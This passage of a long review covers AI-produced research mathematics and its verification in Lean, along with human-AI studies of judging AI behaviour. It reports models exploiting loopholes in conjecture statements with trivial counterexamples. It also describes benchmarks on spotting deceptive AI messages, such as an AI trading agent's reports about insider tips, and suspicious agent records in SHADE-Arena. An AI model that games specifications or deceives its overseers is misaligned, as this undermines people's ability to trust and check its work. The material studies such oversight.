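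Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time each participant needed to reach a given score. A model that takes 20 hours to reach a score an expert reaches in 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37 because there were so few tasks. The human standard was demanding because at least two of the 24 experts attempted each task and only the best attempt counted, while the model's figure was an average over repeated runs. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

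The tasks had quick feedback and results that were easy to verify, which suits AI. Deciding beforehand which of these problems deserved 40 hours of computing would not have had quick feedback or a result that was easy to verify.

Models look less impressive when they have to rank experiments before seeing any results. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six frontier models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose, rank and forecast small follow-up experiments. A separate AI system then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors judged the results. The auditors considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models' first choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke could not show that it was better than taking the first experiment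 the model had written. No people ranked the experiments, so the study cannot show whether experts would have done better.

### Agreeing with what researchers value

Other studies use researchers' own choices as the standard. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, for example, trained a model to judge papers by their citations. The model also worked on papers from later years and unfamiliar fields, and it kept its advantage when the researchers compared papers with similar topics, dates, authors and institutions. But citations are the kind of proxy Tao warns about, and a model that learns to propose highly citable work may widen the gap between being cited and being useful.

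Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed on which of two was better only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, when only judgements made with strong confidence were counted. Baig and colleagues then narrowed these to the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on the five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred proposal in 77% of these pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed in 60%, and almost every model's results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

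There is some evidence that experts recognise differences that models miss, at least when the differences are large. But the test left out most of the close cases, where the experts had trouble agreeing, and no one carried out the proposals to see whose judgements were right. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that the test showed neither side at its best, because people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, by the reader's estimate, and the model could not search the web.

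*IdeaTaste* compared AI proposals with the papers that people later published. Eleven experienced reviewers also rated 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half published papers, without knowing which were which. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

| | Published papers | All AI proposals | AI proposals unlike any published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 61.5 |
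| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 46.6 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 | 37.9 |
| Share of reviews that guessed "AI" | 39% | 86% | 86% |

The last column suggests that AI proposals unlike anything people have published are usually not good ideas that people overlooked. However, the reviewers recognised most of the AI proposals as AI-generated, so prejudice against AI could have lowered the scores. "Expected success" is also a forecast, and Wen and colleagues' experts did no better than chance at a similar forecast.

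Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. With suitable guidance, the agents covered most of the broad tasks and methods that people worked on, but far fewer of the specific problems. In the field of machine learning systems, 28% of the published papers shared a problem with another paper from the same year, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals matched fewer than 2% of them. Part of this difference arises because the test compared only 300 proposals with more than 5,000 papers, but generating thousands more proposals closed little of the overall gap. The six models were mostly small or open-weight, and none was as capable as Opus 5.5, which beat the experts at designing experiments.

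## Checking OpenAI's results on 372 open problems

OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems on 6 October 2026, less than a month after the Fields medallists objected to AI companies using open problems as a benchmark. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). An average result used as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

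People need much longer than that to check a result. At the pace of First Proof's June grading, the same thirty referees would need more than five weeks to check 722 papers. One of the new papers is 199 pages long.

### Claims, withdrawals and repairs

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reviewed the release on 10 October. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and said it had solved special cases of another 27% (about 100). For 42% of the problems, it supplied a complete proof that the proof checker Lean had verified. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the Lean-verified share at about a third. OpenAI said it would add more Lean proofs as it obtained them, so the two figures may come from different days.

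OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of errors within 24 hours of posting them, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October it had also repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research mathematics. These 17 papers are 2.4% of the release, which is a minimum for the error rate because mathematicians can't have read all 722 papers closely in four days.

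Some of the papers also depend on each other. One concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof uses two other results from the same release, so an error in either could invalidate it. By 20 November the release had grown to 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

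### What Lean checks

To use Lean, a person or an AI model first writes the theorem in Lean's formal language. The statement can use definitions from Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics, or new ones. They then write the proof as code, which Lean expands into basic steps. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

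An author can still leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, which makes Lean accept the statement provisionally, or can declare an unproved statement to be an axiom. Anyone checking a Lean proof therefore has Lean list the gaps and axioms the proof relies on. If there are no gaps and only the standard axioms, the kernel's acceptance is very strong evidence that the proof is correct. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's June proof with the invented theorem could not have passed this check, because Lean would have required a proof of that theorem too.

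The kernel does not know what problem the author had in mind. Suppose someone wants to state the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. They might write:

For every natural number *N*, there are two different primes *p* and *q*, both greater than *N*, with (*p* − *q*)² ≤ 4.

In ordinary arithmetic, this is correct. Squaring makes the order of the primes irrelevant, and two different primes above 2 are both odd, so they differ by at least 2. But Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so when a subtraction would give a negative number, such as 101 − 211, Lean returns 0. Since 0² is less than 4, the primes 101 and 211 count as a pair, and so do any other two primes if *p* is the smaller one. Euclid proved that there is always a larger prime, so the formal statement has a proof a few lines long. The proof would be valid in Lean,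 but it has nothing to do with twin primes.

Rechecking the proof would never expose this mistake. To find it, someone has to read the statement and know how Lean subtracts. The author can easily fix the statement by having Lean treat *p* and *q* as integers, which include negative numbers.

AI models do find such loopholes. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) had models try to prove or refute conjectures from recent papers. One model refuted a conjecture with a graph that has only a single point, and called this a "literal counterexample". The trivial group, which has only one element, refuted another conjecture. The people who posed these conjectures probably assumed that such cases didn't count.

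Mathematicians are sometimes unsure what the original problem was. In January 2026, an AI system called Aristotle proved one version of a problem posed by Paul Erdős, number 728 in an online collection. Sothanaphan (2026) recounts in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that version. Mathematicians considered the problem fully solved only after Aristotle produced another formal proof two days later.

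Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), GPT-5 had instead found existing solutions in papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains the collection of problems. Formal proofs of those ten results would have passed every check without showing that the problems had been unsolved.

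Lean also cannot check whether a result matters. Leech and colleagues note that the October release includes 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models made that ranking. They also report that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. Reading roughly 150 statements is far less work than refereeing 722 papers, but it requires someone who knows both the problem and Lean.

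Until recently, mathematicians could rarely get a formal proof, because translating a proof into Lean was slow and needed an expert. AI has changed this quickly. Quanta reports that a May 2026 attempt by Meta to formalise 26 textbooks was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. A startup, Axiom Math, then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the enormous proof that Nguyen had cited in reply to the medallists. It found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Mathematicians should therefore have fewer AI proofs to check line by line, leaving mainly the statements to check.

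### The zeta function and the Riemann hypothesis

The most celebrated result in the October release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, have real part 1/2. Mathematicians already knew that the nontrivial zeros lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, but they had excluded only a narrowing sliver at each edge. OpenAI's 199-page paper proves that no zeros have real part above 7/8. The nontrivial zeros are symmetrical about the middle of the strip, so none have real part below 1/8 either, and the result excludes a quarter of the strip.

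OpenAI supplied a Lean proof, and a GitHub user, davegoldblatt, replicated the check. This confirms that Lean accepts the proof, but what was proved depends on how the theorem is stated. Leech and colleagues note that the statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a loophole.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The October result follows from Alpöge's theorem, because if every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2, none has real part above 7/8.

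Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and almost all are wrong. This one was too long for any panel of referees to read. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proof at Imperial College London, had posted four questions to ask about any proof checked in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day.

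1. *Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?* The statement was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors, and all produced the same file containing the raw proof.
3. *Does the code prove that statement?* Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that it was exactly the theorem Alpöge's code proved.
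4. *Could the proof exploit a bug in Lean?* Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, which assumes standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false one. They ran on a plain data file, so malicious code hidden in the original program could not have affected them.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took 28 minutes to check the proof, and another took just over three. Two older checkers stopped without a result because they did not support one construction in the proof, but an updated version of one of them accepted the proof. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the same company as the model that had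 helped find the proof, but he published the files and instructions so that anyone could repeat them.

The Lean statement takes up two lines. It means that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean gives it a value there because it requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.

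Alpöge also proved the corresponding statements for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Those statements were new and had not been through Mathlib's vetting. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. Two of them apply only to zeros whose real part is greater than 0, because some of these functions have zeros with real part 0. If Alpöge had written "at least 0", the statements would have been false. That mistake would have been fairly safe, since Lean would not have accepted a proof of a false statement. Mistakes that make a statement true but too easy to prove, like the one about primes, are more dangerous.

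On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without Lean. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

### Success rates when nobody picks the winners

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, all with Lean proofs. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many problems it had tried without success. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledging that other attempts at major problems had failed.

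In its October release, OpenAI reported results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, and full solutions to about 6%. More than 90% of the problems therefore remained open, although the company might have solved more with more than a few hours of computing on each.

Two other tests each started from a fixed set of problems and reported how many the AI solved. Jenne and colleagues collected conjectures from mathematics papers posted since February 2026 and chose 200 at random, with no more than one per paper. They gave all 200 to GPT-5.6 Sol, then gave those it left unresolved to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and those still unresolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro. In *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (2026), Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues attempted 353 open Erdős problems and 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Their system, described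 in *OEIS Open* (2026), keeps a collection of incomplete Lean proofs, which copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly revise. It can also send individual gaps in the proofs to AlphaProof, a program that searches for Lean proofs step by step.

| Problems | Date | Model | Share solved | Who or what checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 353 Erdős problems | May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro with AlphaProof | 9, or 2.5% | Lean |
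| 492 OEIS conjectures | May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro with AlphaProof | 44, or 8.9% | Lean |
| 200 random conjectures from new papers | Second half of 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and GPT-6 Astra Pro | 125 proposed solutions, or 62.5%; about 105, or 52.5%, after review | The same AI models |
| About 4,000 open problems | October 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model | 372, or 9.3%; about 234, or 5.9%, in full | Lean for 42% of the 372 |

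The GPT models in the third row were given much easier problems than OpenAI's later unreleased model, so their results don't show that they were better. Mathematicians have known about many Erdős problems for decades, while a conjecture in a new paper may be one that nobody has seriously tried to prove. An AI reviewer judged that about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two rounds were ones any specialist would have on a standard list of things to try. Counterexamples made up 56% of the proposed solutions in this test, compared with 21% of OpenAI's October results. Nine of the proofs were of conjectures that somebody had already settled in a later paper.

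The checking was also less rigorous. Jenne and colleagues had a fresh copy of each model review its solutions, and the copy may make the same mistakes. The reviewers accepted every solution from the third round. No expert checked the mathematics, and the researchers warn against treating their figures as a rate of newly solved problems. The reviewing models also judged that a substantial share of the early counterexamples probably exploited a missing condition, so AI must have settled fewer than 52.5% of the conjectures as their authors intended.

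The two Lean-checked rates exclude faulty proofs, but they may still count proofs of faulty statements. Both rates predate GPT-6 Astra, but Adamczewski and Bloom used that model in an August trial on 68 open Erdős problems and got nearly the same rate, 3%. So the models available by late summer usually failed on well-known problems, at least on a limited budget.

It is harder to predict which conjectures AI models will fail to resolve. An AI model had scored the conjectures in Jenne and colleagues' sample for how likely someone was to solve them soon. The conjectures that models later proved scored 0.34 on average, and those that stayed unresolved scored 0.26, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The failed attempts were not much help in predicting this either. They often looked nearly finished, so a mathematician could easily think the model was close to a proof. Attempts from the last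 round contained a median of eight smaller results with proofs. But attempts with more of these results were no more likely to lead to a solution in the next round, and according to GPT-6 Astra Pro, a key inequality in one earlier attempt was false.

### Grading the Ramanujan Challenge

The Ramanujan Challenge, which ran in July and August 2026, allows a rare comparison of human and AI grading on research-level proofs. The organisers posed ten problems about formulas for mathematical constants such as π. They had unpublished proofs for eight, and the other two were open conjectures. When the organisers posted the problems, the leading models could not solve any from a single prompt. Within two months, participants, most of whom probably used AI, had submitted correct solutions to some of the problems and a correct formal proof of one of the conjectures. One participant with no higher mathematical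 education found a simpler solution than the organisers' own.

The 228 submissions contained 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues built an AI-assisted pipeline to help grade them (*Ramanujan Challenge Results*, 2026). The pipeline first runs all the code and records whether it works, along with any gaps or added axioms in Lean. One AI agent then summarises the written proof and lists its problems, while another does the same for the code without seeing the written proof. A third agent looks for conflicts between the two summaries. A human or AI grader uses these results to rate the proof and the code separately as correct, partial or having major issues.

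Mathematicians who knew the problems graded the written proofs and most of the code, and a Lean expert graded the Lean code. Sorani and colleagues treated these grades as correct. They had three AI models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, grade 137 written proofs and the code from 120 submissions, with and without the pipeline.

| Share of AI grades | Written proofs, no pipeline | Written proofs, pipeline | Code, no pipeline | Code, pipeline |
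|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the human grade | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| Stricter than the human grade | 13.9% | 18.0% | 8.3% | 10.8% |
| More lenient than the human grade | 20.0% | 18.7% | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| "Correct" when the human grade was lower | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |

The pipeline clearly helped with code. Without it, the models agreed with the human graders no more often than if they had given every submission the most common human grade. With written proofs, the pipeline made the models stricter, so they passed fewer flawed proofs but also marked down more good ones.

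The last row is a share of all the grades, not of the flawed work, but the published figures are enough to calculate the minimum share of flawed work that the models caught. The most common human grade for written proofs accounted for 39.4% of them, so at most 39.4% were correct and at least 60.6% were flawed or incomplete. Without the pipeline, the models therefore passed at most 7.1 of every 60.6 flawed proofs, which means they caught at least 88%. With the pipeline, they caught at least about 92%. The same calculation for code gives a catch rate of at least 48% without the pipeline and 74% with it.

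These figures assume the human graders were right. The graders examined each submission in full, but they also read AI summaries from the pipeline, paid special attention to the issues the summaries listed, and used OpenAI's Codex to help check the work. They may have missed some of the same errors as the AI tools, and those cases would count as agreement. To find out how often either side is wrong, someone would need to plant known errors in the proofs or have other experts grade them without AI.

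## A study of 416 people judging AI behaviour

The human graders in the Ramanujan Challenge had AI help, so nobody knows what they would have caught without it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had people judge the same items with and without AI help and compared their judgements with known answers. About half of the items concern AI behaviour, such as whether a chatbot's message is deceptive.

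The 416 raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Nine raters judged each of 3,957 items, three without help, three with one kind of AI help and three with a second kind, for a total of 35,613 judgements. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, also answered every item. Both companies have since released stronger models.

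### Why both sides make mistakes

Combining people and the model could add little if either were nearly always right, so the researchers looked for tests on which both would often be wrong. They considered more than forty and kept only those on which a trial model scored below 70%. Many of the others had become too easy for models. On one, which involved spotting hidden sabotage in computer code, the trial model scored 95.8%.

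The accuracies below leave out 794 items that the researchers set aside for tuning.

| Dataset | What the rater decides | Items | Sonnet | People without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | Which of four statements about a culture are true | 1,227 | 72.8% | 71.0% |
| Attune | Which of two chatbot replies the user preferred | 800 | 53.4% | 46.1% |
| SafeAgentBench | Whether a household robot should carry out a task | 640 | 78.3% | 84.7% |
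| Liar's Bench | Whether an AI's last message is deceptive | 464 | 46.6% | 46.9% |
| BBEH-Safety | Answers to reasoning puzzles | 300 | 49.2% | 39.9% |
| FACTS | Answers to factual questions that need a web search | 300 | 81.2% | 80.4% |
| Diff-Aware | When the law or medicine calls for treating groups differently | 120 | 84.5% | 37.9% |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an AI agent's record of work is suspicious | 106 | 68.9% | about 61% |

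Because of this selection, we can't infer much from the scores about how often models err in general, but they do show how hard some of these judgements are. Attune and Liar's Bench offer only two answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. Neither the people nor Sonnet did much better than that on either.

### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues define the *opportunity* as the share of items that people get right and the model gets wrong, where taking the human answer would correct an error. The *risk* is the share that people get wrong and the model gets right, where taking the human answer would introduce an error. For Sonnet and people without help, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk was 15.5%. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of all items. The rest of the table can be calculated from these three numbers.

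| Share of all items | People right | People wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 49.8% | 15.5% (risk) | 65.3% |
| Sonnet wrong | 12.7% (opportunity) | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| Total | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |

Replacing all of Sonnet's answers with human ones would gain 12.7 points (the opportunity) and lose 15.5 (the risk), lowering the score from Sonnet's 65.3% to the human 62.5%. A perfect chooser, who took the right answer whenever either side had it, would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. In general, a perfect chooser beats the better of the two by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. With Gemini in place of Sonnet, the opportunity was 13.2%, the risk 14.2% and the perfect score 76.6%.

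It is easy to read too much into the 78.0%. If every question had two possible answers, a coin would be right on half of Sonnet's errors. That would be an opportunity of more than 17%, and a perfect chooser between the coin's answers and Sonnet's would score over 82%. About half of the study's items had only two answers, so some of people's apparent corrections must have been lucky guesses. Shi and colleagues also count it in favour of human judgement that people's errors overlapped less with Sonnet's than Gemini's did, but random guessing would reduce the overlap too.

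Disagreements that follow a pattern are better evidence that people contributed something. In one group of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people would have allowed. But people were also more cautious in general, and refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted. In Liar's Bench, some messages are reports to a manager from an AI trading agent that has received insider tips. Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that people judged correctly, and the reverse happened twice. But Sonnet caught four deceptive reports that people missed.

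On CulturalBench, the number of statements Sonnet marked as true usually indicated who was right when people and Sonnet disagreed. When Sonnet marked more than one, people were right in 96 disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet was right in 133 and people in 20. Using the human answer only when Sonnet marked more than one statement would have raised accuracy on this dataset by about six points. But 93% of the questions have exactly one true statement, and telling Sonnet this might have fixed many of the same errors without human help.

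### Two kinds of AI help

One kind of help, called Top-N, gave the rater up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short argument for it. The answers appeared in random order, and the rater could not see which one Sonnet preferred or how confident it was.

The other method, *iterative subtask delegation*, used Gemini to break the question into smaller ones. Gemini answered each one several times and treated its answer as confident if most attempts agreed. It filled in the confident answers, which the rater could change, and left the others blank. It then either split the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review. The researchers could not afford to test both methods with both models, so any difference between the methods' results may be due to the different models, Sonnet and Gemini.

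Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But accuracy on the items the model got wrong fell steeply, from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's candidates and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's subtasks. The table below converts the published percentages into correct human answers per 1,000 items.

| | No help | With help |
|---|---|---|
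| **Candidate answers from Sonnet** | | |
| 347 items that Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| 653 items that Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 |
| **Subtasks from Gemini** | | |
| 366 items that Gemini got wrong | 132 | 80 |
| 634 items that Gemini got right | 493 | 565 |

The raters with candidate answers gained 48 right answers where Sonnet was right and lost 56 where it was wrong, so their total barely changed. But the opportunity fell from 12.7% to 7.1%, so even a perfect chooser had much less to gain from asking people.

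The raters without help answered the questions themselves and never saw the model's answer, so 36.7% is how often they were right on questions that were difficult for Sonnet. It doesn't measure how many of Sonnet's errors they would have recognised if they had read its answers. The raters with help saw material from the same model, but not necessarily the answer that counted as its own, so their results don't measure this either. On FACTS and CulturalBench, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping a rater.

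That difference had a large effect on FACTS, where accuracy fell by 26.3 points when raters saw the candidate answers. Raters may have picked from Sonnet's guesses instead of looking up the answer. Excluding FACTS, the candidate answers raised overall accuracy by about a point. On Diff-Aware, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

Subtasks did produce slight complementarity. On the items not set aside for tuning, people with Gemini's subtasks scored 66.5%, compared with 64.6% for people alone and 64.9% for Gemini alone. Sonnet alone scored slightly higher than the combination, at 67.0%.

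### How the help misled raters

Sonnet sometimes ranked a wrong answer first but also listed the right one. In those cases, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right answer on Liar's Bench, and 16% on Attune. The raters did not see the ranking, so they could not have been following it. Sonnet may have argued more persuasively for the answers it preferred, although some of these raters would also have been wrong without help.

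In one insider-trading item, the AI agent told its manager that it had received reports of a merger and had considered them in its decision, but had not acted on them directly. The official answer is that the message was not deceptive, because it disclosed the tip. All three raters who worked without help agreed. Sonnet presented both answers, including an argument that the message tried "to obscure the true basis for the trade". All three raters who read this called the message deceptive, but they were less confident than those who worked alone.

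Subtasks could steer people as well. On CulturalBench, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in most sessions it left none for the rater, so people were mainly reviewing its work. In an Attune item about the effects of music on hormones, one of the two replies ended with a question about a movie. Gemini's subtasks included checking whether the user had mentioned a movie. Gemini answered no and concluded that the other reply was better. All three raters who had this help accepted the conclusion, while all three without help chose the reply the user had preferred. But Attune does not show the earlier conversation, in which the movie may have come up, so Gemini's reasoning was sensible given the text it had.

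On a FACTS question about a Danish film director, Gemini's help led three raters to three different wrong names. Gemini had found the right director when answering alone, but it gave the raters only partial answers, and each rater built on a different one.

### Doubts about the cause and the labels

Shi and colleagues do not claim that AI help caused the changes. They ran the three conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. Some groups were also very small. Only 11 people, each judging about 175 items, covered the 640 SafeAgentBench items without help, while 43 people judged the same items with subtasks. If those 11 were unusually careful, the help would look harmful. The published margins of error for the changes account for chance in which items were chosen, but not in which people were.

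Still, both groups with help did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as one would expect if people were following the AI. It would be quite a coincidence if differences in who was in each group had produced this pattern in both.

Some of the official answers are probably wrong too. The researchers required a dataset's labels to be at least 90% accurate, and the wrong labels are likely to be concentrated among the model's apparent errors, as they were in Humanity's Last Exam. If 5% of all labels were wrong and Sonnet had answered those items correctly, one in seven of its "errors" would be correct answers. A rater who agreed with Sonnet on those would appear to have been misled. In one SHADE-Arena item, raters seemed to have relied too much on a model's warning, but the researchers then read the record and found the data theft the model had described. Still, wrong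 labels could explain the whole fall only if raters without help had done remarkably badly on the mislabelled items.

The researchers found and fixed a grading error that had produced most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on the CulturalBench dataset. Raters without help typed their answers in various formats, and the software discarded 25.8% of those answers, compared with 0.08% of answers from raters with subtasks. The researchers have kept the ratings private to protect the raters' anonymity, so nobody else can check them for similar mistakes. They also report that they had no ethics review and no explicit consent procedure.

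### Choosing between people and the model

A perfect chooser has to know the right answer, so it is useful only for measuring what is possible. In practice, a chooser needs some signal of who is likely to be right. Shi and colleagues tried several, including the model's stated confidence and how often it repeated an answer when asked five times. They tested 260 configurations, varying the signal, dataset, adjustments and pairing of people and models. Even when they picked the best rule for each configuration after seeing the results, the combination scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

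Stated confidence and agreement among raters were too weak as signals to reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time. The figure is 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the raters, and guessing would give 50%. One rule chose Gemini every time and so missed all 418 available human corrections. Another compared how consistent the people and the model were, but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 unsafe household tasks that people would have refused.

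A few small gains don't show up in the average. Across all the test items, the best rule for combining Sonnet with people who had no help scored 68.0%, one point above Sonnet alone. A rule that always chose correctly between the two would have scored 79.1%.

The researchers also tested problem selection by having a language model read each question and predict whether people or AI should answer it. The model did no better than many of the users and consultants who tried to predict where AI would fail. Answers combined using its predictions were about a point less accurate than AI's alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had based the model's instructions on patterns from an earlier study, but those patterns apparently did not hold for the new questions.

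### When choosing did work

A 2025 fact-checking experiment had made the idea look more promising. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people and an AI fact-checker judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Google Gemini's answers was accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority view of the human raters was right on 80.6%.

The AI checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those checks that gave the same verdict. Its confidence was 62% or less on 280 sentences, of which it judged 60.5% correctly, compared with 71.3% for people. Having people judge just these sentences and the AI judge the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The 62% threshold was among those that worked best on the same sentences used to measure the gain, so the gain may be slightly overstated. The official labels also came from human raters,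 who may have shared some of the participants' habits of judgement.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of AI help on the difficult sentences. When raters saw the AI's verdict and its reasoning, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. Showing raters the search results and quotations without any verdict was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did no measurable harm where the AI was wrong. When raters had this help, the combination reached 91.3%.

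By a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and the average rater's accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate. But dividing the sentences between people and AI still worked, with a combined score of 90.3%.

Later studies tried the approach on a wider range of tasks and gained much less. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested it on nine datasets with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The model alone was right on 68.9% of the test items, and the best combination of the model and people was right on 69.3%. The study had little chance of distinguishing such a small gain from luck. The opportunity was only 8.9%, and on tests of deception the model's confidence gave no indication of whether its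 answers were right.

Xu and colleagues also gave raters the model's two most likely answers on the items where it was least confident. This raised human accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. The second result is less worrying than the steep fall Shi and colleagues later found, but neither study gives much reason to think that candidate answers help people catch a model's mistakes.

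The fact-checking experiment may have worked because the AI gave a good warning when its answer was likely to be wrong, and because the raters could look things up. People judging whether a chatbot is lying have neither advantage, at least with the methods tested so far.

### The wider record of people working with AI

A much larger body of research has found similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result in standard deviations so they could compare experiments that measured different things. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

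When people were better than the AI, people and the AI together did better than either alone, by an average of 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered its performance by 0.54.

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In nearly all the experiments, a person received the AI's advice and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If that is right, people will become worse at judging when to overrule AI as it overtakes them, which is when others hope to rely on their judgement.

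Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI that pick from a fixed set of answers, and the average loss may not apply to every period or task. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in studies from 2022 and 2023. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or picture, showed a small average gain, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

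Another possibility is that participants had no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Human–AI combinations tended to do better when participants found out whether their answers were right. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains if people also had this feedback, and with losses if they did not. The researchers call the evidence tentative because few of the experiments deliberately varied the feedback.

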